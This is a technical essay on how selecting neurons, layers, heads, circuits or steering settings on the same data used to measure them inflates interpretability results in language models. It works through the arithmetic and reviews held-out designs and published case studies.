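A contrast localizer selects many units at once. *A Study of Crosslinguistic Influence in Language Models* (2026) keeps the 5 percent of neurons in each module with the highest t-statistic for grammatical over ungrammatical sentences. A t-statistic is a difference divided by its standard error, so for a neuron with no real preference it behaves roughly like a draw from a standard normal distribution. The top 5 percent of such draws average 2.06. The top 1 percent, the cut-off in *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025), average 2.67. Measuring the selected neurons again on the same sentences would therefore give an average t-statistic above 2 even in a network with no grammar neurons. Averaging over more neurons shrinks the random error but leaves the bias at 2.06, so the figure shows a wrong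 value with a narrower error bar.

Patching studies typically rank attention heads by average effect and keep the top few. *The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2026) computed each head's effect on the first 30 of 90 texts and listed the three largest effects for each model size. These effects are probably overestimated because they were selected as the highest of many estimates. The other 60 texts could provide estimates without this bias. *HydraHead* (2026) points out that the drop measured after knocking out a head can also understate what that head does, because a backup head may compensate.

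Choosing prompts is a selection step too. *Localizing Circuits for Deductive Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models* (2026) ranks heads by their average effect over pairs of clean and corrupted prompts, but first discards pairs in which the corruption barely changed the model's prediction. This is reasonable because the score divides by that change and would become very large if the change were near zero. But the averages then cover only prompts on which the corruption works, so they don't support a claim about prompts in general.

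In steering, researchers search over layers and strengths. In *Sweep Less, Steer More*, Hundia, Goyal and colleagues (2026) tried 110 settings for each behavior, combining 22 layers with 5 strengths. They chose the setting on validation examples and reported the result on test examples. *Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026), a study of steering against sycophancy (a model's tendency to agree with the user), notes that choosing the strength on the test data would inflate the results. The study therefore used half of the questions for tuning, although only 85 to 88 percent of the test questions were new.

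### Circuits chosen by the score that judges them

Circuit discovery involves the largest search because the candidates are sets of components. A network with a thousand connections has more possible circuits than any experiment could test. Most methods avoid this by scoring connections one at a time, but the noise still accumulates. If the effects of connections added up, the estimated effect of a circuit of *k* connections would include the upward noise from all *k* estimates. Suppose each estimate has a standard error of *s*, and noise determines which connections make the top 5 percent. The bias in their combined effect would be about 2.06*ks*, whereas the random error of a sum of *k* independent estimates is √*k* × *s*. For 50 connections, the bias would be 103*s* and the random error 7*s*. Effects in a real network interact, so these figures are only a rough guide, but they show why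 faithfulness measured on the discovery prompts can look high and precise.

Testing on new prompts removes that bias, but it doesn't fix a flaw in a metric used for both the search and the evaluation. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) found that faithfulness is highly sensitive to small changes in how the researcher ablates the rest of the model. For example, setting the ablated activations to zero tests whether the circuit includes the mechanism that makes the model output a name at all, whereas setting them to an average takes that mechanism as given. Automated methods aim to maximize faithfulness under one type of ablation, so they have an advantage when the evaluation uses the same type.

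*Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* measured how much this can reduce performance. It ran four automated discovery methods, compared circuits of the same size from the same method, and checked whether the circuit with the better faithfulness score also performed the task better on held-out prompts. Often it did not. In one setting, where removed components were set to zero, choosing the circuit with the better faithfulness score in these wrongly ordered pairs reduced held-out performance by an average of 11.75 percentage points. That average covers only the wrongly ordered pairs, so it is not the expected loss from using faithfulness in general.

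Researchers often report the smallest circuit that reaches some level of faithfulness, so its size also depends on the level they choose. *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (2026) compared a standard model with one trained to resist adversarial inputs, using the indirect object task. At 70 percent faithfulness, the standard model had the smaller circuit. At 80 and 85 percent, the two models tied. At 90 percent, the standard model needed 4,000 connections and the robust one 1,000, and at 95 percent they needed 16,000 and 2,000. The paper reports all five levels, but a researcher who picked one after seeing the results could have concluded that either model had the smaller circuit. Mueller and colleagues instead compare discovery methods by the area under the curve of faithfulness against circuit size, so the ranking doesn't depend on a single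 threshold.

### The arithmetic of the winner's curse

Once the selection step is known, its effect is fairly easy to estimate. Write each candidate's score as

score = θ + *s* × *z*

where θ is the candidate's true effect, *s* is the standard error and *z* is a random draw from a standard normal distribution. Suppose there are *m* candidates, none has any effect, and their noise is independent. The chance that all *m* draws fall below a value *x* is Φ(*x*)^*m*, where Φ(*x*) is the chance that one draw does. Differentiating gives the probability density of the highest draw, and averaging over it gives the expected maximum

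*e*_m = ∫ *x* · *m* φ(*x*) Φ(*x*)^(*m*−1) d*x*

where φ is the normal density. The best score then averages *e*_m × *s*, although every true effect is zero. The integral has no simple formula for large *m*, but a computer evaluates it at once.

| Search | Candidates (*m*) | Expected best, in standard errors |
|---|---|---|
| 12 layers | 12 | 1.63 |
| 32 layers | 32 | 2.07 |
| 22 layers × 5 strengths | 110 | 2.54 |
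| 32 layers × 32 heads | 1,024 | 3.25 |
| Every neuron in a small model | 37,000 | 4.2 |
| Learned features across many layers | 2 million | 5.0 |

The last row is realistic. For *GateWatch*, a system for monitoring language models, Spanioli and David (2026) rank three yes-or-no measurements of every learned feature at every layer, typically millions of candidates. They rank on one set of examples and report accuracy on another, so the selection does not inflate their results.

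The expected best grows slowly with the number of candidates, *m*. It never exceeds √(2 ln *m*) standard errors, even when the candidates' noise is correlated. Going from 32 layers to 1,024 heads multiplies the candidates by 32 but raises the inflation by only 57 percent. The standard error *s* shrinks with the square root of the number of prompts, so about two and a half times as many prompts would offset the larger search.

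A probe that has learned nothing has a true accuracy of 0.5 on prompts with equal numbers of each label. With 200 prompts, the standard error is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 200), or about 0.035. If an investigator tests one such probe at each of 32 layers, the highest accuracy will average 0.5 + 2.07 × 0.035, or about 0.57. Testing that best layer as if it were the only one would give a one-sided p-value of about 0.02. At least one of the 32 probes would be significant at the 5 percent level in about 81 percent of such studies.

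| Expected best accuracy when every probe is at chance | 200 prompts | 5,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Standard error of one probe | 0.035 | 0.007 |
| Best of 32 layers | 0.573 | 0.515 |
| Best of 1,024 heads | 0.615 | 0.523 |

With 5,000 independent prompts, the inflation for 32 layers is 1.5 points. That would raise a chance accuracy of 0.50 to 0.515, which no one would build a claim on, but it could decide a comparison between two layers at 0.90 and 0.91. The noise is somewhat smaller at these higher accuracies, because the standard error of an accuracy *p*, √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), falls as *p* approaches 1.

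### When some candidates have real effects

The calculation above is for candidates that are all equally good, which is the worst case. If one is far better than the rest, it wins whatever the noise does, and its score is almost unbiased. With two candidates whose true effects differ by δ, and independent noise of the same size, the winner's score exceeds its true effect on average by

√2 × *s* × φ(δ / (√2 × *s*))

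This comes to 0.56*s* when the two are equal, 0.44*s* when they differ by one standard error, and 0.06*s* when they differ by three. The winner's curse therefore matters for a layer whose effect exceeds its neighbor's by half a standard error, but hardly at all for a head whose effect is ten times that of any other, provided the errors on all the heads are small.

For a large set of components, a different approximation is more useful. Suppose the true effects are normally distributed with variance τ² and the noise has variance *s*². Then a component's true distance from the average component is, in expectation, its measured distance multiplied by

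τ² / (τ² + *s*²)

This fraction is the reliability of the scores, in the same sense as in the brain-imaging debate, and an investigator can estimate it without new data by scoring every component on each half of the prompts and correlating the two lists. If the correlation is *r*, the reliability of the scores from all the prompts is 2*r*/(1 + *r*). A correlation of 0.6 gives 0.75, meaning that about a quarter of the top components' apparent lead over the average is noise. The correction relies on the assumption that effects are normally distributed. If a handful of heads produce nearly all of the behavior, it will shrink their effects too much.

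As a related check, *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* divided each set of test sentences into five parts of 200 pairs, ran the localizer on each part, and found that the selected units still overlapped reliably. This is good evidence about which units respond to syntax, but it does not show that their measured selectivity is accurate, because noise can inflate a unit's score each time even if the localizer selects that unit every time.

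### Why correlated layers inflate less

Probe accuracies at different layers are correlated. The residual stream changes little from one layer to the next, so probes at layers 15 and 16 tend to fail on the same prompts. If a test set happens to contain easy prompts, accuracy rises at every layer, which gives no layer an advantage in the selection.

A simple model makes the point precisely. Let the noise at any two layers have correlation ρ, and split each layer's noise into a part that all layers share and a part of its own. The shared part has an average of zero and does not affect the ranking. Only the layer's own part, with standard deviation *s*√(1 − ρ), takes part in the contest. The expected best under the null is therefore

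*e*_m × *s* × √(1 − ρ)

With 32 layers and 200 prompts, the expected best accuracy falls from 0.573 when ρ is 0 to 0.552 when ρ is 0.5 and 0.523 when ρ is 0.9. Nearby layers are more alike than distant ones, so no single ρ describes them exactly. Attention heads compute separate outputs and probably share less noise, so the estimate that assumes independence is a better guide for them.

A jagged layer plot suggests that the best layer won partly by luck, since independent noise would make neighboring layers differ by about 1.13*s* on average even if their true scores were equal. A smooth plot suggests that little noise is specific to each layer. *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers* (2026) uses this argument to defend its choice of layers. The three best candidate layers differed by less than 0.015 on the study's probe score, a partial correlation. When the researchers reevaluated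 the chosen layers on a separate test split, the scores differed from the original ones by 4.3 percent on average and by 14.1 percent at most. The test score was lower in nine of twelve models, as expected from selection bias, although the paper attributes the largest gap to having fewer repetitions.

If accuracy varies so smoothly across layers that layers 14 to 20 are practically tied, reporting the best one's accuracy inflates the result only slightly. But the claim that the information is "at layer 17" has almost no support, because another set of prompts could easily have favored layer 15.

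### How large the inflation is in practice

Jeon, Cho and Suh (2026), in *Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models*, measured this kind of inflation directly. Their subject was networks trained on electroencephalography (EEG), recordings of the brain's electrical activity from electrodes on the scalp. They trained a probe at each internal stage of six networks and compared two ways of picking the stage to report. If ŝ is the stage with the best validation score, the selection penalty is

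penalty = highest test score at any stage − test score at ŝ

The penalty is how much higher the reported score would have been if the researchers had picked the stage by its test score. They computed it for 36 cases, using six networks on three data sets, with each network both trained and with random weights. The penalty averaged 0.034 and reached 0.191. It was zero in ten cases, because both methods picked the same stage or stages with equal scores.

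Averaging the published penalties separately for each data set shows where the problem lies.

| Data set and task | Validation / test windows | Average penalty | Largest penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| APAVA: detecting Alzheimer's disease | 157 / 159 | 0.075 | 0.191 |
| BCI IV 2a: which movement a person imagines | 1,152 / 1,152 | 0.016 | 0.042 |
| Lee2019: which movement a person imagines | 520 / 2,600 | 0.011 | 0.041 |

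The comparison is rough because the second row uses accuracy and the others use AUROC, but the data set with the fewest test windows had by far the largest penalties. Its 159 five-second windows also came from only four people, and windows from one person resemble each other, much like prompts from one template.

The penalty can include more than the winner's curse. If the validation and test sets have the same size and come from the same population, selecting on either gives equally good stages on average, so the whole expected penalty is inflation. If the validation set is smaller, as in the third row, selecting on it tends to give a somewhat worse stage, and the penalty also includes that loss. If the two sets contain different people, a stage may suit one group and not the other. The 0.191 is therefore a difference in one case and doesn't measure noise alone.

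Selecting on test data also changed conclusions. Jeon and colleagues tested a localization claim, that some intermediate stage was better than the network's output stage. The output stage is itself one of the candidates, so picking the stage with the best test score can never show that the intermediate stages are worse. In 9 of the 36 cases, the stage chosen on test data seemed to beat the output, but the stage chosen on validation data scored more than 0.01 below it. For one network on the Alzheimer's task, choosing on validation data turned a lead of 0.006 into a deficit of 0.139.

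An advantage for an intermediate stage survived in 11 cases. The largest was 0.202, but an untrained copy of that network showed almost the same advantage, so the cause was the network's architecture, not what it had learned. Choosing a stage on validation data is also uncertain. For one network on the Alzheimer's task, several stages were nearly tied, and the choice differed between two runs. The measured benefit of training was 0.011 in one run and 0.104 in the other.

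These results come from six EEG models and small groups of people, and the researchers call their study exploratory because they settled the protocol after seeing early results. The error arises the same way in language models, but the numbers should not be carried over to them, since their test sets are often larger.

### Neurons and steering in language models

In *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026) audited 17 language models with 0.6 to 72 billion parameters for similarities to the brain, such as neurons that respond to a single concept. They measured selectivity by *d*′, the distance between a neuron's average responses to two kinds of input, divided by the spread of its responses. In one representative model, the most selective neurons had a *d*′ of about 6 on the data used to find them. On held-out data it was about 2, and several concepts did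 no better than made-up ones.

A drop of two-thirds is much larger than the figures for layers, as expected, because the search covers many thousands of neurons instead of a few dozen layers, and neurons share less noise. Concepts also tend to have few examples. Suppose an investigator compares 8 sentences about Paris with 10 neutral ones. The standard error of *d*′ for a neuron with no preference is about √(1/8 + 1/10), or 0.47. The highest *d*′ among 37,000 such neurons would average about 4.2 standard errors, or 2.0. The actual average would be higher, because the investigator must also estimate the spread from 18 sentences, and a neuron whose responses happen to vary little gets an inflated score. A held-out *d*′ of 2 is still a substantial difference. The selection exaggerated a real effect for some concepts and produced a false one for others.

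Wu and colleagues also examined the operating point in steering, by steering each model toward a concept and measuring how much more likely it became to mention that concept. With a common set of default choices, the effect grew steadily with model size across one family of models, from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. This could be read as evidence that concepts become easier to steer as models grow. The earlier steering literature had not made this claim, and Wu and colleagues present it as a conclusion that an unadjusted procedure would suggest.

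They traced the trend to three choices. The first was the unit of strength. The same raw coefficient displaced the residual stream by 12 percent of its length in one model and 27 percent in another, with no clear relation to model size. The second was the metric, the probability of a single target token, which didn't measure whether a competing concept also became more likely. The third was a fixed operating point two-thirds of the way through the network, whereas every model responded best at about four-fifths. When the researchers corrected the first two choices but kept the fixed point, the share of concepts that passed all the tests varied between 25 and 88 percent from model to model. When they chose the layer and strength using some concepts and measured the effect on others, the share was between 71 and 100 percent, with no significant trend.

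The steady rise in the original plot depended on how Wu and colleagues measured it, but their experiment is too small to show that no rise exists. They conclude that correcting any one of the three choices removes the trend. After correction, however, the estimated slope was still positive, at 0.31 per doubling of model size, with a 95 percent interval from −0.11 to 0.73. They acknowledge that this does not rule out a moderate trend.

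No one had searched for the fixed operating point, so the winner's curse did not affect it. It still belongs on the list of selection steps, because a choice made by habit can mislead as badly as one made by looking at the results. A layer that suits one model and not another creates a difference between them.

A ranking rule can also determine what kind of component a study finds. Wu and colleagues looked for neurons that respond to numbers. When they ranked neurons by linear correlation with the number, they found only neurons whose activation rises or falls steadily, because a neuron that responds more to 20 than to 1 or 40 has a low linear correlation. A rule that allowed for curves found such neurons in every model. The ranking rule also affected results for language-specific neurons. When researchers ranked neurons by their estimated effect on the loss, switching off Chinese-specific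 neurons harmed Chinese more than English in all 17 models, but switching off English-specific neurons harmed English more than Chinese in only five. When they ranked neurons by how strongly they fired, each result held in seven of the nine models tested. More data would not resolve these discrepancies, because each ranking rule selects for something different.

### A case where choosing the layer cost little

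Other studies report much smaller losses. *Can Linguistic Reasoning Vectors Enhance Multimodal Reasoning Ability?* (2026) tested whether a vector taken from a language model could improve the reasoning of a vision-language model. To choose the layer at which to add the vector, the researchers tried every candidate layer on 100 training examples for each of six benchmarks, then ran the full evaluation at the best one. They also ran the full evaluation at every layer to find the highest possible score. Averaged over the benchmarks, the highest possible score exceeded the score at the chosen layer by 0.0, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.3 percentage points for the four combinations of model and vector source.

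A researcher who had picked the layer on the evaluation data would have overstated the average accuracy by at most about 0.3 points compared with the held-out choice. The evaluation sets had between 304 and 4,241 examples, and most had over 600, which keeps the noise low. Adding a vector also leaves most answers unchanged, so the scores at different layers rise and fall together. Part of the gap may reflect a slightly worse layer rather than inflation, because the held-out choice used only 100 examples.

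A bias of 0.3 points is small relative to an accuracy of about 68 percent, but it should be judged against the effect that the researchers claim, and steering effects are often small. In the case with the largest gap, the vector raised accuracy from 66.6 to 67.5 percent, a gain of 0.9 points. Choosing the layer on the evaluation data would have raised the gain to 1.2 points, a third more. The paper's central comparison is between vectors from the language model and vectors from the vision-language model itself. On the same model, the language model's vectors led by 0.8 points with held-out layers and by 0.5 with the best layers, so the ordering did not change.

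### When plentiful prompts make the bias negligible

One could object that interpretability researchers can easily collect more data. Scanning a person's brain is expensive, but a language model can process thousands of prompts in minutes. With enough prompts, *s* would become tiny and the winner's curse would disappear.

In many probing studies, picking the best layer inflates accuracy only slightly. *Character Information in Language Models* (Acharya, Rimal and colleagues, 2026) trained probes to read facts such as a word's last letter from 16 language models, with 800 examples per task and 12 layers to choose from. The highest accuracy at any layer exceeded the accuracy at a layer chosen on held-out data by only 0.001 to 0.019, depending on the task. If the layers were independent and the accuracy were 0.5, the expected inflation would be 1.63 standard errors of 0.018 each, or 0.029. The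 measured values are all lower, as expected when layers are correlated. In such a study, most of the conclusions would hold even if the layer were chosen and scored on the same data.

The objection assumes that the prompts are independent, but in large prompt sets they often aren't. In the earlier example of 20 templates with a correlation of 0.1, 500 prompts were equivalent to 147 independent ones. Ten times as many prompts from the same templates are equivalent to only about 193, so the expected best of 32 chance-level probes is 0.57, the same as with 200 independent prompts. With 20 templates and this correlation, the effective number of prompts can never exceed 20/0.1, or 200, even if the set contains a million. Correlation between layers would lower the inflation here too, but only to the extent that a template's quirks affect all layers alike.

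Changing the prompt template can move a circuit's score far more than sampling more names for the same template would. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) tested circuits for the indirect object task in GPT-2 on several versions of the prompt. One circuit, found on sentences with two people, had a faithfulness of 0.07 on that version, −0.41 with filler text added, and −0.62 with three people. This circuit recovers almost nothing even on its own prompts, so it is a poor example of a circuit that fails to generalize.

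Some behaviors offer few examples, even when the model runs fast. *PRISM* had 2,560 validation responses for each model, but they came from only 16 scenarios. For one model, only two responses contained an unsafe action, and both came from the same family of scenarios. The paper reports balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to the safe and unsafe classes, so half of that model's score depended on two related responses. Any layer that happened to classify both correctly gained a large advantage.

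Steering has a different limit, because a person or program has to judge the generated text at every setting. *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* (2026) describes a search over two layers and five strengths, then a finer search around the best combination, with five questions at each setting. Hundia and colleagues used 50 validation examples for multiple-choice questions and 32 for free-form answers, and they note that such small sets limit precision. With 50 examples and a true accuracy of 0.5 at every setting, the standard error is 0.07, and the highest measured accuracy among 110 independent settings would average 0.68, which is 18 points too high. Neighboring settings are far from independent, so the real inflation is smaller, but even a third of those 18 points would be 6 points.

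## Selecting on one set of prompts and testing on another

Measuring a location's effect on prompts that weren't used to choose it removes the winner's curse, no matter how many locations were searched. Splitting a set of prompts takes less effort than running a separate localizer scan, but it is easy to do badly because prompts that look new can share a great deal with those used for selection.

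### The order of work

1. State the claim and the metric. The claim should name the behavior, the kind of input and the candidate locations. The metric should include the intervention, for example the average change in logit difference after replacing a head's output with its average.
2. Split the prompts into selection data and test data before computing any scores.
3. Select the location using the selection data alone. This step includes every choice that depends on scores, such as the layer, the number of heads, the steering strength and which prompts to discard.
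4. Freeze the result. Write down the location, the expected direction of the effect, and any vector or average activation that the intervention will use.
5. Measure the effect on the test data once, and report it whatever it turns out to be.

If a researcher gets a weak result in the last step, switches from zero ablation to mean ablation and tests again, they have started selecting on the test data. If the location has no effect and the noise in each attempt is independent, the best of five attempts will average 1.2 standard errors above zero. Attempts on the same prompts share much of their noise, so the real inflation would be smaller by an unknown amount.

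### What the two sets must not share

The test prompts should be new in every respect the claim generalizes over. A claim about sentences with a repeated name covers other names, objects and wordings, so the test prompts need new ones of each. A claim that a certain layer is best for steering toward concepts in general should be tested on new concepts, as in the corrected analysis by Wu and colleagues.

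Test prompts can leak into the intervention as well as into the choice of location. A steering vector is often the difference between a model's average activations on two sets of prompts. If the test prompts contribute to those averages, the vector partly fits their noise, even if the layer was chosen using other prompts. The same applies to the weights of a probe and, to a lesser degree, to the average activation used in mean ablation. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* avoids this problem. For each grammatical phenomenon, it uses 500 sentence pairs both to choose the units and to compute the replacement activation, then measures the model's accuracy on another 500 pairs.

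Related prompts, such as a prompt and its corrupted version or several phrasings of one question, should stay on the same side of the split. Mueller and colleagues' benchmark MIB writes every arithmetic problem in six wordings, so a random split would put the same sum on both sides. To test whether a circuit handles new sums, a researcher has to keep all six wordings of each sum together. Testing it on new wordings means holding out a wording instead. Testing both at once means holding out some sums and one wording, and discarding the prompts that combine a familiar sum with the new wording or a new sum with a familiar wording.

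### How a random split of templated prompts leaks

The earlier example had 500 prompts from 20 templates, with a correlation of 0.1 between the effects on prompts that share a template. Suppose the model has 1,024 attention heads, none of which has any effect on average, and effects are measured in standard deviations across prompts. A researcher splits the prompts at random into two halves of 250, picks the best head on one half and tests it on the other.

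Each half contains about a dozen prompts from every template. A head's average in either half is therefore off by two amounts. One comes from the model's quirks on these 20 templates and is nearly the same in both halves. The other comes from individual prompts and differs between them. With *T* templates and *n* prompts in each half, the variances of the two are ρ/*T* and (1 − ρ)/*n*, so the errors in the two halves have a correlation of about

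(ρ/*T*) / (ρ/*T* + (1 − ρ)/*n*) = 0.005 / (0.005 + 0.0036) = 0.58

More than half of the inflation survives the split.

| How the researcher splits the 500 prompts | Best head's score on the selection half | Same head's score on the test half |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.30 | 0.18 |
| By template, ten templates to each half | 0.38 | 0 |

A researcher who treats the 250 test prompts as independent would calculate a standard error of 0.063. The false effect of 0.18 would then be almost three standard errors above zero and would seem to have passed a held-out test.

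Using more prompts from the same templates makes this worse. With 2,500 prompts in each half, the correlation between the two errors rises to 0.93 and the false effect on the test half rises to 0.22, because the noise from individual prompts averages out while the noise shared by the two halves remains.

Whether this counts as a leak depends on the claim. If a researcher claims only that a head matters for these 20 templates, a random split is correct because the templates' quirks are part of what the researcher is measuring, but few papers make so narrow a claim.

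The syntax study faced this problem because its main source of sentences, a benchmark called BLiMP, is automatically generated. As a check, the researchers took only the grammatical sentences, randomly labeled half of them "ungrammatical", and ran the localizer on two separate portions. The two sets of selected units overlapped by 1.03 percent, about what would be expected by chance. This rules out units that are selected regardless of the contrast. But random labels also remove any real difference between the two groups, including differences peculiar to BLiMP's templates, so the check cannot show whether the original units respond to grammar in general or to the particular kinds of errors in BLiMP's ungrammatical sentences.

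For a better test, the researchers ran the localizer on three other benchmarks, which differ from BLiMP in sentence length and construction. The selected units overlapped with the BLiMP units significantly more than expected by chance. One benchmark had only 40 sentence pairs. The units selected from its two halves overlapped less with each other than the units from the full set did with BLiMP's, probably because 20 pairs are too few to select units reliably.

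### Choosing a design

| Design | What it estimates | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Single split | The effect of one named location | Fewer prompts for both selection and testing |
| Cross-validation with selection inside every fold | The average effect of whatever the search picks | One search per fold, and possibly several locations |
| Leave-one-template-out | The same, on wording the search never used | One search per template, and it needs many templates |
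| Location fixed in advance | The effect of that location | It may be the wrong place |

A single split is the simplest way to search for a location and then test that specific location. The statistical power it loses depends on how the researcher divides the prompts. Suppose one of 144 heads has a true effect of 0.3 standard deviations, the others have none, and 200 independent prompts are available. The last column gives the chance of choosing the right head and then finding a significant effect in a one-sided test at the 5 percent level.

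| Prompts for selection / testing | Chance of choosing the right head | Chance of detecting its effect | Chance of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 / 150 | 32% | 98% | 31% |
| 100 / 100 | 64% | 91% | 58% |
| 150 / 50 | 83% | 68% | 57% |
| 0 / 200, right head known in advance | – | over 99% | over 99% |

Using too few prompts for selection does the most damage here, since a precise test of the wrong head is of little use. The last row shows how much a correct hypothesis from earlier work saves, but that work must have used different data. If a previous paper found the head with the same well-known templates, testing it on new names in those templates is just another random split.

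Testing a location fixed in advance gives an unbiased estimate of the effect there, but a small effect does not rule out a larger one elsewhere. For example, the literature may suggest the middle layer when another layer has a larger effect, as was the case with the conventional steering layer that Wu and colleagues examined.

Cross-validation makes better use of scarce prompts, but it repeats the search in each fold (a round with a different part of the data held out), and the search may select different locations in different folds. Suppose it selects layer 14 in seven of ten folds, layer 15 in two and layer 20 in one. The average score over the folds then measures how well the search procedure works and is not an estimate for layer 14. A researcher who wants to name a single layer can rerun the search on all the prompts, report the cross-validated score as the performance of the procedure,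 and list the layer selected in each fold.

If the folds select different layers but score equally well, the property is probably readable across a range of layers. In the syntax study, the two halves of the data had 63 to 95 percent of their selected units in common, depending on the grammatical phenomenon. In the five-part check described earlier, the share of units that all five parts selected ranged from 21 to 84 percent. Some decline was inevitable, because all five parts had to select the same unit and each part contained fewer sentences than a half. Even so, a single search on 200 pairs would select many units that a search on another 200 pairs would not.

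The results from the ten folds are also not independent, because any two selection sets share eight-ninths of their prompts. A *t*-test across folds that ignores this overlap can overstate the evidence.

Leave-one-template-out is cross-validation in which each fold is a template. In the example with 20 templates, the standard error of the average effect would be roughly 0.08, compared with 0.12 when a single split leaves ten templates for testing. The method requires 20 searches, one for each held-out template. It also needs templates that differ by more than a word or two, because holding out one of several near-copies changes little.

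### A language network in language models

*The LLM Language Network* (AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues, 2025) describes the best-known held-out localizer for language models. Neuroscientists locate the brain's language areas by comparing its responses to sentences and to lists of made-up words. AlKhamissi and colleagues gave language models the same materials, 240 sentences of 12 words and 240 strings of 12 non-words. They recorded every unit in the residual stream after each layer (131,072 units in an eight-billion-parameter Llama model) and ranked the units by the *t*-statistic for sentences over non-words. The top 1 percent formed the model's "language network".

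They then ran two tests on these units without reusing the 480 localizer stimuli. The first measured the units' responses to new sentences, new non-word strings, scrambled sentences, and sentences with invented content words. The units responded most strongly to ordinary sentences, as the human language areas do. Because the stimuli were new, the winner's curse cannot explain this selectivity.

In the second test, the researchers ablated the top units in ten models, setting between 0.125 and 1 percent of all units to zero, and measured performance on three language benchmarks. For comparison, they ablated equally many units chosen at random from the rest of the model, repeating this with three random samples. Ablating the top 0.125 percent had a large effect on performance (a drop of 0.8 standard deviations), whereas ablating random units had a small one (0.1). With the top 1 percent ablated,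 one model continued "The quick brown fox" with "foxfool foolfoolfoolfool". After a random ablation of the same size, it still produced "jumps over the lazy dog".

The researchers did not use the benchmarks to choose the units, so selection noise cannot have inflated the measured damage. When they used the units to predict human brain scans in a data set made of short passages, they also kept all the sentences from a passage on the same side of each split.

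But showing that removing these units impairs language does not show that they serve only language. AlKhamissi and colleagues acknowledge that a model without these units cannot understand its input, so it fails at any task presented in words. This makes it hard to distinguish a language network from units that the model needs for every task.

### Could outlier neurons explain the result?

Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025), in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, propose that the units the localizer selects may matter for a reason unrelated to language. Some neurons in large models have activations up to 20 times as large as others in the same layer, and storing their values imprecisely can ruin a model's performance. If the localizer tends to pick such outliers, setting its top units to zero would ruin performance whatever those units do. Zeroing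 a random sample of units would seem harmless because the sample would contain few outliers.

Splitting the data does not help here, because the damage is real and would appear on any prompts. The problem is zero ablation, which sets a neuron's activation to a value it may seldom take. This can push the rest of the network into a state it never normally enters.

The selection half of the argument is less certain. AlKhamissi and colleagues ranked units by a *t*-statistic. Multiplying a neuron's activations by 20 multiplies both the difference in means and its standard error by 20, which leaves *t* unchanged, so large activations alone do not get a neuron selected. The random-label check in the syntax study also suggests this, since outliers that were selected regardless of the labels would have appeared in both portions. Outliers could still be selected if they respond differently to sentences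 and non-words.

The syntax study also repeated its ablations with an average activation in place of zero.

| Average drop in accuracy on held-out pairs | Selected units | Random units | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | 7.6 points | 1.7 points | 5.9 points |
| Mean ablation | 7.9 points | 5.8 points | 2.1 points |

Intervening on the selected units still did more damage than intervening on random units, but the difference shrank by almost two-thirds. This only partly answers the objection. In five of the seven models, the average activation was close to zero, so the two interventions were nearly identical. The study also examined grammatical errors instead of the contrast between sentences and non-words.

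Hanna and colleagues prefer circuits, which must be both necessary and sufficient for the task. They test them by patching in activations from a corrupted prompt. They found circuits for ten tasks in five models, keeping for each task the smallest circuit that recovered at least 85 percent of the model's performance. They used this threshold to select the circuits, so meeting it is not evidence that the circuits are good. Running one task's circuit on another task is more informative, because they did not use the second task's prompts to select the circuit.

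By this measure, circuits for grammatical tasks worked better on other grammatical tasks than on tasks requiring reasoning or factual knowledge. But the circuits shared few connections. The median overlap between two grammatical circuits was 0.15, only slightly above the 0.11 between a grammatical circuit and a circuit for one of the other tasks. The results suggest some shared mechanisms for grammar, but no single language network of the kind neuroscientists describe in the brain.

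### Ten folds for theory of mind

AlKhamissi and colleagues also looked for units specialized for theory of mind, the ability to reason about what other people believe. Their localizer contrasted ten stories about false beliefs with ten about outdated photographs, maps or signs. Ablating the selected units gave the expected pattern in only four of ten models.

A localizer this small may have picked the wrong units. If a unit's average responses to the two kinds of story differ by half a standard deviation, its expected *t*-statistic with ten stories of each kind is only 1.1. About 1 percent of units with no preference will score above 2.6 by chance, and these would usually outrank it. With 240 stories of each kind, its expected *t*-statistic would be 5.5.

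Tsvilodub, Klumpp and colleagues (2026) built larger localizers in *On Emergent Social World Models*. They used GPT-5 to write 100 new stimuli for each condition, based on four kinds of experiment that had located the theory-of-mind network in human brains. These experiments used false beliefs, moral judgments, economic games or the intentions behind what people say. They combined the stimuli into eight localizers and applied them to 20 models.

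They checked the selections with ten-fold cross-validation. In each fold, they chose units using 90 percent of the stimuli and tested whether those units responded differently to the two conditions in the remaining 10 percent.

| Localizer | Folds with a significant difference |
|---|---|
| All stimuli combined; moral judgments; economic games | 9 or more |
| False beliefs; communicative intentions | 8 or more |
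| Stricter versions, requiring a difference in every pairing of conditions | 5 to 7 |

A coding error left one of the three stricter localizers out of these results. The lower counts for the other two may reflect noisier selection, as Tsvilodub and colleagues suggest, or low statistical power, since each fold tests only a tenth of the stimuli. The high counts show that the selected units distinguish new stories of the same kind. Because one model wrote all the stories from a few examples, they may resemble each other the way prompts from one template do.

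Passing this test did not guarantee that the units mattered for behavior. On separate benchmarks, ablating the units from the moral-judgment and communicative-intention localizers did not reduce theory-of-mind accuracy clearly more than ablating the least responsive units. Ablating units from the false-belief and economic-game localizers had a clearer effect. *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks* (2025) makes the same kind of comparison with low-activation units in 16 models. In the syntax study, too, the phenomena with the most consistently selected units did not show significantly larger ablation effects. A claim that a behavior depends on the units therefore needs evidence from held-out ablation, because held-out selectivity does not measure that dependence.

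### How MIB separates discovery from evaluation

Benchmark organizers can enforce a split that individual researchers might otherwise forget or relax. Mueller and colleagues give each task in MIB four sets of prompts. Researchers discover circuits on the training set and tune their methods on the validation set. They can check progress quickly on a public test set, but the official ranking uses a private test set that they never see. They upload their circuits, and the organizers' system scores them.

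The private set is needed because people who try many variants on the public test set and keep the best are selecting on it. Repeated submissions to the private set could also leak information, but much more slowly, because each submission returns only scores.

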